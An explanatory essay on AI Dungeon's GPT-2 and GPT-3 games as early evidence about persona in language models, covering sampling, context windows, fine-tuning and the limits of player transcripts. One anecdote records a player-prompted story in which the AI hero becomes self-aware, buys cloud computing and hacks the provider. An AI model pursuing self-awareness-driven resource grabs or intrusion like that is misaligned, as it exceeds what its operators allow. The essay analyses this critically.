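# AI Dungeon and GPT-powered fiction games as early evidence about language model behavior

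## Language models, text adventures and the question of persona

AI Dungeon is a text adventure, a game in which the player reads a description, types an action and reads the result. In most such games people wrote the descriptions in advance, but in AI Dungeon a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, writes them during play. The games site mxdwn reported that the research scientist and writer Janelle Shane had her character eat the moon in December 2019. In the exchange, which *Eat the moon* reproduces, the player turns into a dragon, flies into space and types "Eat the moon". The game replies, "You fly over to the moon and eat it", and adds that the player feels very full.

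Nick Walton, the student who built the game, had written no rules about moons or eating them. The game first ran on GPT-2 and, from mid-2020, also on GPT-3, both OpenAI language models. It gave many people their first long sessions with a model that nobody had trained to be an assistant. Players had it write wizards, scientists and historical figures, and some drew conclusions about the model itself. Their transcripts are early public evidence on whether a language model has a character of its own, which researchers still debate. How much the transcripts can prove depends on how their text was produced.

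### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define the relevant kind of model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text so far, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Given the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It learns to assign these probabilities in training, when a program runs it over a very large body of human writing, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to reduce the errors.

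To produce text, the software around the model draws one token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token based on the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply is long enough.

Suppose the text so far is "You open the chest and find a", and suppose that only three words could follow. (A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.)

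| Next word | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| sword | 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.50 |
| letter | 0.3 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| snake | 0.2 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

The software picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.63, the chest holds a letter. The text now ends in "find a letter", so words such as "from" or "addressed" become likely next, while the probability of "hisses" drops close to zero. If the number is 0.91, the player finds a snake instead, and the next few sentences will probably describe a bite or an escape.

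This is why a reroll gives a different story. When a player presses AI Dungeon's "retry" button, the game discards the model's reply and draws another from the same starting text. In the example, a second draw matches the first with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so this word changes 62% of the time. If every token had the same chance of matching, a ten-token reply would come out the same about once in 16,000 rerolls. Each new token also alters the probabilities of all the later ones, so the differences build up. Software that always took the most probable token would return the same reply every time, but such text tends to repeat itself.

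*2019*, an essay in the 50 Years of Text Games series, includes a transcript in which the player rerolls one of the model's continuations. The player's character, a wizard named Ragnar, has opened a book in a language no human could understand. The player adds that Ragnar's mind vibrates with an alien frequency. In the model's first continuation, Ragnar feels "weak and tired". The player rerolls, and in the new continuation Ragnar feels "stronger and more energetic" than ever before. The player keeps this version and then tries to fly.

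Both replies came from the same model and the same starting text, and neither is the model's settled opinion of what the book does. To learn about the model, one has to look at many draws. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) generated 800 continuations of each test sentence to find out how the model tends to describe men and women. A transcript that a player posts online contains only one draw at each step, often one the player liked better than earlier draws.

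### Prompts, context windows and training

The prompt is the text that the model continues. The context window is the most text the model can use when it makes a prediction. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. In a long game, the opening scenes no longer fit in the window, so they stop affecting the model's predictions unless the software puts them back.

The software sometimes sent the model much less text than the context window allowed. According to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019), the first version of AI Dungeon sent only the initial prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action, leaving out everything in between. Later versions sent the last eight exchanges and let players pin facts, which the software inserted into every prompt. If a wizard in the story has a dead brother, the model can use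 that detail only while it appears in the text it receives. After that, the model may give the wizard a sister, or a happy childhood with no siblings.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which Brown and colleagues say usually contains thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. It changes the model's parameters, so it affects every later session. A prompt changes only what the model reads, and its effect ends when the text leaves the context window. Walton fine-tuned GPT-2 on interactive stories for AI Dungeon. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 its tasks entirely through prompts, without fine-tuning. When they included several worked examples in a prompt, they typically used 10 to 100.

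The full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in November 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Brown and colleagues found that larger models made better use of the examples in a prompt, on tasks such as removing stray symbols from a word. They did not test whether larger models also stay closer to a character described in a prompt, though the result makes that plausible.

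A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the single line "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "Paris" or with a second quiz question, since the web contains plenty of both. An assistant-trained model has had further training, often from human ratings of its replies, to answer as one helpful character. Shanahan and colleagues write that companies give a chat program a friendly persona (a stable default character) through this kind of training and through a hidden prompt that describes the character and supplies sample dialogue. They add that the training can make a model less creative.

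GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were base models. Walton's fine-tuning on stories made GPT-2 more likely to write stories, but it did not train the model to be an assistant. A player of AI Dungeon in 2020 therefore met whatever character the opening text set up. This is the main reason the early transcripts are useful for studying character in language models. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that the default character of a language model "might be something like that of a helpful assistant", although users can prompt it to play a vast range of others. Someone who opens a chat program today meets that default character first, and cannot easily tell which of its habits come from the assistant training.

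### The parser game and the text-only game

Older text adventures work differently. In Zork, which programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in the late 1970s, the world is a database. The game has 191 rooms, 211 objects and a vocabulary of 908 words, 71 of which are distinct actions (Lebling, Blank and Anderson, *Zork*, 1979). The parser, which interprets the player's commands, reduces each one to one action and at most two objects. It first checks that every word is in its vocabulary. It then looks for the objects, and accepts one only if the player is carrying it, if it is in the same room, or if it is inside something else within reach. A few things, such as the player's own body, are always available. Prepositions help determine the action. "Knock down the thief with the rusty knife" becomes STRIKE, with the thief and the knife as its objects, while "Knock on the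 thief" becomes RAP.

The program then looks up what the action does to the objects and updates the database. Lebling and colleagues print the full record for a stack of banknotes in the bank vault, which gives the stack a weight of 10 and marks it as readable, portable and flammable. The player's inventory is also a stored list. In one of their sample sessions, the player checks the inventory and sees a lamp, a sword, a platinum bar and a jade figurine. After a thief passes through, the player checks again and sees only the lamp.

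Zork's designers also foresaw that players would try silly things, such as eating the scenery, and wrote replies for them. When a player types "eat buoy", the program puts the buoy in the player's possession and prints a stock joke about the buoy not agreeing with them.

AI Dungeon has no parser and stores its world only as text. A player can type any action, and the model continues from there. When the dragon eats the moon, the only record is a sentence in the story. While that sentence is in the prompt, the model is less likely to describe a moonlit night. Once it drops out, the moon can reappear. The model can also continue from references to things the story has never mentioned. Late in the session with Ragnar, the player decides to "rebuild the library" by magic. No library appears earlier in the transcript as printed in 50 Years of Text Games, but the model has the wizard rebuild it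 and put all the books back in their places. Zork would have checked for a library among the objects within reach and rejected the command.

Some later designers have tried to combine a language model with a stored record of the game world. *PAYADOR* (2025) describes a story game that records places and possessions and uses a language model to predict how each action changes that record. In one test, the player tries to enter a kitchen without the key. The model's version of the world still occasionally disagreed with the stored one.

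The games' characters differ in the same way. Zork's thief is there to hinder the player by stealing treasure, and a programmer can point to the routine that makes him do it. Ragnar's temperament and wishes in AI Dungeon come from the text so far and the probabilities the model computes from it, so no one can look up his goals in a file.

### One speaker or many

If a player has the model write a wizard's speech in one game and a physicist's lecture in the next, is there one speaker behind both, with its own views and aims?

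Whether a single speaker with its own aims lay behind every character mattered to people asking if language models were tools, which serve their users' purposes, or agents, which pursue their own. Such a speaker would make even a story-writing program a sort of agent. Brown and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they suggested that useful language systems might need to take "goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". GPT-3 had been trained only to make predictions.

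People behave differently at work and at home, and actors play different roles, but in every case there is what *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) calls a "person behind the mask". The paper denies that the same holds for characters that a language model produces. Shanahan and colleagues likewise deny that a base model has any "true authentic voice", and compare it to a simulator that can run a great many characters.

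"Role play with large language models" bases part of its argument on rerolling, which means having the model generate a reply again. It imagines a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. The user gives up and asks for the answer, and the model names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user rerolls that answer, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A person who had thought of an object would name the same one again, but the model had only been producing answers consistent with its earlier ones.

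The argument is convincing about the object but weaker about character, because a model could leave the object open until the last moment and still lean the same way on every question of value. Even a steady leaning would not be enough to establish a speaker. GPT-3 has a stable leaning that it would be odd to call an aim. Brown and colleagues found that, with prompts such as "The detective was a", it favoured a male word over a female one for 83% of 388 occupations.

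The evidence for a single speaker would be stronger if a wizard and a physicist, generated from unrelated openings, kept pressing for the same thing over many rerolls. If their views and wishes changed whenever the opening lines did, that would be evidence against a single speaker. Both patterns are hard to detect in games because the player writes much of the text. Every line the player types becomes part of the next prompt, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that users can unintentionally coax a model into a role this way.

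## AI Dungeon on GPT-2, 2019

Nick Walton was a computer science student at Brigham Young University when he entered a hackathon, a short programming contest, in March 2019. He had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers. In that game one person, the dungeon master, describes the world and decides what happens when the players act. Walton wanted a program to be the dungeon master, and he built one on GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the month before.

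### The spring version

Walton wrote the opening sentences and the verbs that began each action. Boing Boing reported that GPT-2 wrote everything else, including the rest of each action. In the sample session in 50 Years of Text Games, the player enters a dungeon looking for the necromancer who killed their family. GPT-2 describes a room and then lists four actions, which begin "You attack", "You use", "You tell" and "You go". The next four actions begin the same way, and the first is "You attack me with a slice of bread; you don't get a chance."

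Players could only choose from this menu. Walton described the design in a post on the blog of his university's Perception, Control and Cognition Laboratory. mxdwn's *AI Dungeon 2 is an "Infinite" Text-Based Adventure Game* quotes the post, which gave "computational cost" as the constraint. A menu of a few lines reduces the computation needed because the software can generate the replies in advance, store them and reuse them for the next player. It cannot do this when players type whatever they like.

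The menu also meant that GPT-2 wrote nearly all the text of a session, including the player's actions. Players therefore did little to steer the spring transcripts, but the small model's text was too incoherent to show much about character. In the sample session, the necromancer is never mentioned after the opening, although the software included the opening in every prompt.

Accounts of this version differ on its release date and its model's parameter count. *50 Years of Text Games* dates the release to 15 April 2019 and quotes what Walton wrote at the time. Harris (2020), in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*, quotes Walton as saying May. April is more likely because Walton gave the May date from memory about eight months later. Some sources give the small GPT-2 117 million parameters and others 124 million. Both figures refer to the same model, because OpenAI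 first published the lower number and later corrected it.

### The December version

Walton rebuilt the game around the full GPT-2, which was about twelve times as large as the model behind the spring version. He fine-tuned the model on amateur interactive fiction and let players type anything instead of choosing from a menu. He released the new game as AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December 2019. In his announcement, *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!* (2019), he promised that "Any thing you can express in language can be your action".

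The new version's stories were far more coherent, and they astonished Walton. The larger model may not be the only cause, because several things had changed at once. Players now wrote part of each story themselves, and the software sent the model more of the earlier text. It is unclear whether the fine-tuning was also new. 50 Years of Text Games lists it among the December changes, but in September AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019) had already described the spring version's model as fine-tuned.

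Players ran the game on Google Colab, a free service for running code on Google's computers. Every new session downloaded the five-gigabyte model again, and each download cost Walton's laboratory 30 to 40 cents. Commenters in the Tildes forum thread *AI Dungeon 2* repeated Walton's figure of $10,000 a day. Walton told Harris that the charges came to over $20,000 within a few days, while 50 Years of Text Games gives a total of $50,000 in three days. The $20,000 figure may be an earlier count, since Walton also recalled that the bill passed $30,000 before the laboratory prepared to stop paying. At 30 to 40 cents each, $50,000 would pay for 125,000 to 167,000 downloads, which fits the 100,000 players Walton reported for the first week if some of them played more than once.

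Walton took the game offline, and fans began sharing the model file among themselves. The instructions in the AIDungeon code repository recommend a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory for running the game at home and warn that a turn can otherwise take minutes. Walton and his brother Alan then founded a company, Latitude, to run the game as a website and a mobile app.

The spring version had drawn a few thousand players, while the new one had passed a million by February 2020. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported in August that the game had more than a million monthly active players and had produced 18.5 million adventures. These figures come from Walton.

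### One turn of the code

Walton had published the game's code, which Hua and Raley (2023) read in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*. They distinguish the code that defines the language model from the code around it, which any developer can replace. Almost everything that turned GPT-2 into a game was in the surrounding code. Suppose the player controlling the wizard Ragnar types "search for another book".

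1. A file called play.py has printed a ">" and is waiting for the player's line. It checks whether the line is a command such as "revert" or "save". If so, the program carries out the command and the model never receives the line.
2. This line is an action, so the program rewrites it as a sentence in the second person: "> You search for another book."
3. A part of the program called StoryManager joins the sentence to earlier text. The full prompt consists of a short statement about the player's character and setting, the last eight exchanges and the new action.
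4. Another part, GPT2Generator, converts the prompt into tokens, runs the model to produce a continuation and converts the new tokens back into words.
5. GPT2Generator then tidies the text. It cuts off an unfinished last sentence, changes the first person into the second and corrects the punctuation. It also replaces any of 114 swear words with asterisks, unless the player has switched that filter off.
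6. The program prints the result, and StoryManager stores it with the action as the newest exchange.

The prompt uses ">" and "You" because Walton's fine-tuning stories did. The repository's instructions show that these stories followed a line such as "> You search for food" with the result. A prompt that ends in such a line resembles the training text, so the most likely continuation is the result of the action.

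The model receives the player's lines and the game's replies as a single text to continue. In a session that a player posted under *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!*, several of the game's replies begin with ">", the mark for the player's lines, as in "> You kill it." GPT-2 had learned to predict the player's lines as well as the storyteller's.

The tidying in step 5 affects what readers can conclude from a transcript. If the model writes "I am afraid" as narration, the player sees "You are afraid" and cannot tell whether the model was describing a narrator's feelings or the hero's. Walton also told Harris that he had done "a decent amount of work to control repetition", so published sessions make GPT-2 look less repetitive than it was. The program also ended a story when it detected a stock ending, and one player won just by typing "live happily ever after".

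### Revert, alter and remember

Hua and Raley are most interested in three commands that let players change the text the model works from. "Revert" takes the story back a step, and its code does little more than lower a counter. "Alter" lets the player rewrite what the model has just written. "Remember" lets the player pin a fact.

Hua and Raley call these commands "true collaboration between human users and deep learning models". They prefer altering a passage to asking for a new one, which they describe as starting over "as if no lessons had been learned". But altering a passage doesn't train the model either. It changes only the prompt, so the same mistake is just as likely in a new game.

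Within a single game, though, a small edit can override the model's defaults. In a game about an American inventor who breeds unicorns, the model made the inventor a man, although the opening had not specified a gender. After the players changed one pronoun from male to female, the model wrote a later line in which "she" announces the first unicorn calves.

The same players had more trouble when they tried to play as a unicorn. They used "alter" to add to the story that the explorer was talking to a unicorn, but the model kept treating the player's character as human. In another round they pinned the fact with "remember", and the model wrote plausibly for a hero who was not human. The altered sentence had also been in the prompt, so pinning a fact can help even when the story text in the prompt still includes it.

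### How a story loses a fact

Suppose that the context window holds 1,000 tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-2's actual 1,024. The player has pinned 100 tokens of facts, and each exchange, meaning the player's action and the model's reply, takes 75 tokens. The number of exchanges that fit is:

(1,000 − 100) / 75 = 12

This count includes the exchange the model is writing. Suppose that in exchange 1 the player meets Tomas, a one-eyed ferryman, and does not pin the detail about his eye. Exchange 1 is still in the window when the model writes exchange 12, but the program drops it to make room for exchange 13. If Tomas returns then, even the best model can only guess how many eyes he has.

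A later mention can keep part of the description in the window. If Tomas's name comes up again in exchange 10, the name stays in the window until exchange 21, but the missing eye doesn't unless exchange 10 mentioned it too. A returning character can therefore keep his name and lose every other detail. If the model gives Tomas two good eyes in exchange 10, that mistake stays in the window after the original description has dropped out.

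Pinning the fact solves the problem for Tomas, but it uses up space that recent events could have filled:

| Pinned tokens | Tokens left for the story | Whole exchanges that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 13 |
| 100 | 900 | 12 |
| 400 | 600 | 8 |
| 700 | 300 | 4 |

The actual games lost facts before the context window filled up. The December version included eight past exchanges in each prompt, so it would have lost the detail about Tomas's eye by exchange 10. The spring version included only a single block of recent story and would have lost it by exchange 3.

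Latitude later taught players to work around the limit. Its help page *Playing AI Dungeon* explains that the AI can process only about 1,000 words at a time. The software puts the pinned "Memory" at the start of that text and a separate "Author's Note" a few sentences before the end.

### What players and reviewers noticed

Reviewers were impressed by how much the game could respond to. PC Gamer's *This AI writes a text adventure while you play it* found that nearly any input got a response, and likely a surprising one. Stories could go well beyond fantasy, as when Walton started a band with a group of skeletons.

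In a session that appears in the comments under *AI Dungeon 2 is Released!*, a player made AI Dungeon 2 itself the hero and typed "Gain self awareness". The game described the hero's unease at discovering that it was a computer program. When the player decided to buy processing power from Amazon, the text turned into an encyclopedia entry on Amazon's cloud service. It took on the tone of a security manual when the player decided to hack the service.

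Later the player had the hero create GPT-2, and the game described it as an algorithm "developed by Nick" that could recognise objects and images. In fact, OpenAI developed GPT-2, which handles only text. The model had no special knowledge of itself and wrote about an AI much as it wrote about a wizard. The unease is poor evidence of an inner life, since fiction often depicts machines waking up uneasy and the player had asked for an awakening.

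Most complaints were about coherence. One reviewer quoted in 50 Years of Text Games compared the game to "undergrad improv with a really terrible partner", and Harris wrote that it sometimes lost track of a situation over several turns. The reviewer in Futurism's *Get Ye Flask* played a game in which every character was called Dan. Players reported seeing a car and a truck in a fantasy kingdom.

The short context window can explain an error only if the relevant fact had already left the prompt. It can't explain the car, because every prompt included the statement that set the story in a medieval-sounding kingdom. In another game from the first days, a spy asks a policeman whether he is a robot. The reply contains the answer "Yes I am", and a few lines later in the same reply the policeman says that he is not a robot. The earlier words were still in GPT-2's context, but its output was inconsistent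 about who was speaking or what had been said. The recurring Dan also looks like a weakness of the model, which probably kept reusing a name that was still in the prompt.

The game also got stuck in loops, which is almost the reverse of forgetting. A player reported that after 15 to 20 prompts, the game answered "call the cops" with line after line of "The first the cops". In another session, the hero takes a cure for a zombie plague and the game starts repeating "You feel strong". The player asks to go home to mom, and later to resurrect a man called Kevin, but the game keeps giving the same sentence.

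When a phrase fills the prompt, the model is likely to write it again, and the new copies go into the next prompt. A shorter memory would have broken this loop sooner. "Revert" could also break it by removing the repeated lines. Walton told Harris that repetition was worse at a low temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random.

Lost context causes a different group of errors, such as a companion from an early scene who returns as a stranger, or a quest that drops out of the story. A player can check for it by counting back to see whether the relevant fact is still in the prompt. If it isn't, the player can pin the fact there and reroll the reply many times. Lost context caused the error if it mostly disappears, and the model is responsible if it persists. The reviewers of 2019 did not report such tests, and most printed one session each.

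GPT-2's characters changed constantly, but this is weak evidence against a single speaker behind them. A model that cannot keep a policeman's story straight for one reply would also fail to express a steady set of aims, even if it had one.

The characters' opinions are also hard to use as evidence because a character may just be agreeing with the player. In one session the player tells a peasant's sister, JJ, that she is not real, and JJ says she knows this is right. The player then asks for JJ to know the truth, and the game has the hero tell her that she is real. When the player tells her she is in a video game, she answers, "Yes I am, but it doesn't matter, because I'm happy now". JJ has mostly agreed with whatever the player last told her, though this answer, read alone, would suggest a character at peace with an odd situation.

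## The GPT-3 version, and how far it could stand in for GPT-3

On 14 July 2020 Walton announced that paying players of AI Dungeon could switch to Dragon, a new model Latitude had built on GPT-3. 50 Years of Text Games puts the change in June. Both dates may be right, since Latitude had tested the model with some players before the announcement.

Publishers Weekly reported in August that a subscription was $10 a month, while a commenter in the forum thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) had put it at $5 in mid-July. The magazine's figure is probably more reliable because its reporting included an interview with Walton. New subscribers could try Dragon free for a week.

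### A more coherent storyteller

Walton mainly claimed that Dragon was coherent. In AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*, he showed parts of a story that he said stayed equally coherent for hundreds of actions. In the story, the player finds the Book of Essence and reads whole sections of it, and the model invents a system of magic and a theory of why it works. Walton conceded that the sample might be "slightly cherry picked". He compared Dragon with the spring 2019 version, whose model had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, rather than with the full GPT-2 that players had been using since December.

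Janelle Shane made the fairer comparison by playing as a goose in the GPT-2 game and again in July 2020. She told Publishers Weekly that the game was now "much better at remembering that I have wings and a beak".

The blogger Kaj Sotala described a similar change in *GPT-3 space opera*. The older game had amused him but became incoherent very quickly. With Dragon, he typed whatever occurred to him and got a fitting response much of the time, which he found "scary". He wrote an opening about a prince in an imperial starfleet who wakes to alarms, and the game added an unidentified ship to the story. Its captain, a space marine called Gruz, says his vessel is the DS41 Seablaze and that he has been waiting for the prince. Sotala sometimes deleted the end of a reply or asked for more text, but he reported no other edits.

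The character Gruz keeps the same name, ship and errand for eight exchanges. Incoherence could have hidden any steady aims GPT-2 had, but it is much less likely to have hidden any in Dragon, the GPT-3 version.

Gruz is less consistent about who commands whom. He first places his marines under the prince's orders, and later says that the prince has orders to assist him. The prince checks his story three times. The ship's computer finds the Seablaze in its archive, the recognition codes match, and the Emperor's order proves genuine. Gruz could therefore be an honest officer, but nothing had settled that in advance. If Sotala had rerolled the reply about the codes, the model might have written a mismatch, and Gruz would have become a pirate.

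### Why experimenters used the game

Anyone could download GPT-2, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and offered access through an API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and receive a continuation. When OpenAI (2020) announced the API on 11 June, people had to request access, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that only "qualified customers" would receive it. OpenAI (2021) kept the waiting list until November of the following year. In the summer of 2020, someone OpenAI had not approved could still reach a version of GPT-3 by subscribing to AI Dungeon.

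In the game's custom mode, the player writes the opening text, which can be the start of a quiz, an essay or an interview instead of an adventure. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) reproduced an email from a reader who had noticed players using such openings to question GPT-3 about matters outside the game.

One of these experimenters, a blogger writing in *GPT-3* (2020), asked the game questions to test its understanding of the world. The first results were disappointing, but they improved after the blogger switched from the default model to Dragon and lowered the randomness. Dragon could handle sentences with the same grammar but different sensible readings. When a man shot a bear in his pajamas, it placed the bear in the jungle, and when he squished a spider in his pajamas, it placed the spider in the pajamas. But when asked whether Venus or an elephant was larger, it chose the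 elephant, even after the blogger had supplied similar questions with their answers.

The blogger called this a large blind spot in GPT-3, "Assuming the standard API doesn't do better". The API might have done better, since someone with access to it had already reported better answers to one or two of the blogger's earlier questions.

### What Latitude had changed

On 2 August 2020 Walton (nickwalton00, 2020) warned on Twitter that AI Dungeon was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". He explained that in custom mode GPT-2 wrote the first reply, the text the game adds to the player's opening before the player has done anything. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. A subscriber who had paid specifically for GPT-3 asked where Walton had disclosed this before. Walton answered that it affected an extremely small number of requests and that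 "Basically the entire game runs on GPT-3".

Using GPT-2 for the first reply was fair to ordinary players, since GPT-2 wrote only one reply in an adventure of 200 turns, but it was misleading for experimenters. If a tester types 20 riddles as 20 separate custom openings, GPT-2 answers all 20, so failures in such tests are no evidence about GPT-3. A tester could avoid the problem by deleting the first reply and asking the question on a later turn.

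The first reply also affects longer sessions, because it stays in the prompt. Sotala had written his own opening, so if the rule already applied when he played, GPT-2 introduced the mysterious ship and GPT-3 wrote the replies that followed.

Walton listed several other changes in the same thread. Latitude had fine-tuned Dragon on text adventures, which weakens conclusions about GPT-3's usual style and subject matter. If a scientist interviewed in the game turns out to have a secret laboratory, the adventure stories may be the cause. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering plain questions, since adventures usually follow a question with an event instead of an answer. Fine-tuning is a less likely source of Dragon's factual knowledge. If Dragon correctly explained how a medicine works, GPT-3 had probably learned that in its original training.

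Dragon's prompt held only about the last 1,000 tokens, roughly half of GPT-3's window. At 75 tokens an exchange, Dragon's prompt fits 13 exchanges and GPT-3's window fits 27, so only GPT-3's window would still include a promise that a character made 20 exchanges ago. The limit also affects tests that teach a task through worked examples. At 40 tokens each, at most 25 examples fit in Dragon's prompt, compared with 51 in GPT-3's window.

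The same limit qualifies Walton's claim about hundreds of actions, because each new passage could fit the last dozen exchanges well while the plot as a whole wandered.

Latitude had also disabled certain tokens, either to improve performance or to make the output safer. Software can do this by setting a token's probability to zero and scaling up the others so that they still add up to 1. In the earlier example of the chest, "snake" had a probability of 0.2. Disabling it leaves 0.8 to share between the other two words:

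sword: 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

letter: 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

Rerolling would then never produce a snake, and a player might conclude that GPT-3 never puts snakes in chests. Walton did not list the disabled tokens, so the absence of a word or topic from Dragon's stories is weak evidence about GPT-3. The words that replaced the missing ones also became more common than they would have been in GPT-3's unrestricted output.

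Finally, the game still trimmed the ends of some replies, as the GPT-2 version had. This makes it hard to judge whether GPT-3 would have finished an argument, corrected itself or drifted off the subject. GPT-3's raw output drifted fairly often. In one continuation from the API, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette turns into a notice about the Cremation Association of North America.

Together, these changes make a failure in the game weaker evidence about GPT-3 than a success. But players chose which successes to show. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a discussion from the same period, contributors pointed out that people kept the best rerolls and shared only the interesting sessions. The game did not save the replies that players discarded.

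Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of five draws is correct is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

A player who rerolls up to four times will usually have a correct answer to post, and the model will appear to readers to know the subject. The transcript still shows that the model can produce the answer, but readers can't tell how often it does so unless the player reports the number of attempts, as one contributor to the discussion had begun to do.

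### Which model was Griffin?

Some players who believed they were testing GPT-3 had never selected Dragon. The free model was called Griffin, and accounts differ on what it was. The commenter who gave the $5 price wrote in mid-July 2020 that the free game ran on the older model, GPT-2. A week later, the blogger with the spider question described the default as a hybrid of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Alex Mitchell (2021) identifies Griffin as GPT-2 in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, but Latitude's *What is Griffin?* describes it as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model developed by the research group EleutherAI.

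Most of these accounts are consistent when read in chronological order. The free game used GPT-2 until July 2020, when Walton confirmed on Twitter that a smaller version of GPT-3 had replaced it. That model was the Griffin of 2020. Latitude later reused the name for a different model, which an AI Dungeon development roadmap lists among recent updates as "New Griffin (a fine-tuned GPT-J model)." The "hybrid" probably combined the smaller GPT-3 with GPT-2, which wrote the first replies in custom mode. Mitchell's identification is out of date for the period after July 2020.

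Many experimenters wanted to see GPT-3 learn from examples in the prompt. Larger models do this better, so a smaller version was a poor substitute for the full one. A failure on Griffin, the smaller model, is therefore weak evidence of what the 175-billion-parameter model could do. A transcript labelled only "AI Dungeon, GPT-3" may come from either model, so interpreting it depends as much on its date and the player's settings as on its text.

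### Count Grey and the fine-tuning stories

Players noticed that certain characters kept appearing uninvited. The best known was Count Grey, who appeared in unrelated adventures and derailed them with godlike powers, according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes. Others were a fantasy character called Kyros, a vampire called Victoria, and two mad scientists, Dr. Kessel and Dr. Kovas. Players on the message board 4chan joked that Count Grey had a secret, sinister agenda.

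The names came from the fine-tuning data. For the December 2019 game, Walton had taken stories from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateur writers publish branching fiction. The stories totaled about 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes of text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. Some of the site's writers were upset to find their stories in a public code repository, and 50 Years of Text Games reports that they later noticed their own characters' names in AI Dungeon's output. In 2021 a player read through the stories and traced most of the recurring characters to them. Many of these characters came from violent or sexual stories, which became an issue in that year's dispute over content.

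Walton described Dragon's fine-tuning material only as "AI Dungeon data" and text adventures. This may have meant the same collection. It may also have included sessions people had played on GPT-2, in which case Dragon could have learned Count Grey from the older model's output.

A small collection can have this effect because fine-tuning comes last and because its stories look like the game. When the prompt describes a hero entering a castle, the text resembles the fine-tuning stories far more than it resembles a news report, so the names from those stories become likely. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "Count Grey" to 2% each time a story introduces a new character. In an adventure that introduces 30 characters, the chance of meeting him at least once is:

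1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

If the probability had been one in 100,000, the chance would have been 0.03%. Once the Count has appeared, his name is in the prompt, which makes it even more likely to appear again.

A model with no single persona can still favour certain characters. A player who meets the Count, a powerful nobleman, in both a pirate story and a detective story could easily suspect a single speaker behind them, and recurrence across unrelated openings is one of the signs of a single speaker. But the hero and the innkeeper in the same scene do not share the Count's ambitions, and in another sample the model writes the scene without him.

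The same caution applies to traits that aren't tied to a named character. If the scientists in AI Dungeon are often sinister, part of the reason may be Dr. Kessel and Dr. Kovas in the fine-tuning data. Players could not separate the influence of fine-tuning from that of GPT-3's original training from inside the game. Someone with access to the API could have given the same opening to GPT-3 without Latitude's fine-tuning, drawn many continuations from each model and counted how often a sinister scientist appeared.

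### Marcus and Davis's test

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted to test whether GPT-3 could reason about everyday situations. OpenAI refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their questions through the API in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) gives the results of all 157 tests. They used most prompts twice, once at temperature 0, where GPT-3 always returns its most probable continuation, and once with some randomness.

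Each prompt began a short story and left GPT-3 to continue it. In one, "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of bleach into your cranberry juice, cannot smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that "you" ended up in hospital, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. When they replaced the bleach with grape juice, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They counted this as a failure, since people often mix the two juices.

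The pair of results supports their doubts about GPT-3's understanding, but it may have another explanation. The model predicted harm after bleach, suntan lotion, lubricant and grape juice alike. Stories usually end badly when someone accidentally adds something to a drink, sniffs it and cannot smell anything, and GPT-3 may have followed that pattern and given too little weight to the ingredient. In that case, neither its success with the bleach nor its failure with the grape juice is good evidence of how much chemistry it knows.

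Marcus and Davis scored 71 continuations as successes (about 45%), 70 as failures (45%) and 16 as flawed (10%). They called these numbers "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged others from using the collection as a benchmark. They had designed the questions to be hard, included near-duplicates, and tried them first on AI Dungeon. They dropped any question the game answered reasonably and kept no record of the dropped questions. The article that drew on the tests, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), was less restrained; its subtitle said the model "has no idea what it's talking about".

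Marcus and Davis dropped the easy questions, which makes it impossible to calculate a failure rate. The table below shows what the rate would have been if they had kept those questions and GPT-3 had succeeded on all of them. The numbers of dropped questions are invented, because nobody knows the real number.

| Tests dropped | Total tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 157 | 70 | 45% |
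| 50 | 207 | 70 | 34% |
| 150 | 307 | 70 | 23% |
| 500 | 657 | 70 | 11% |

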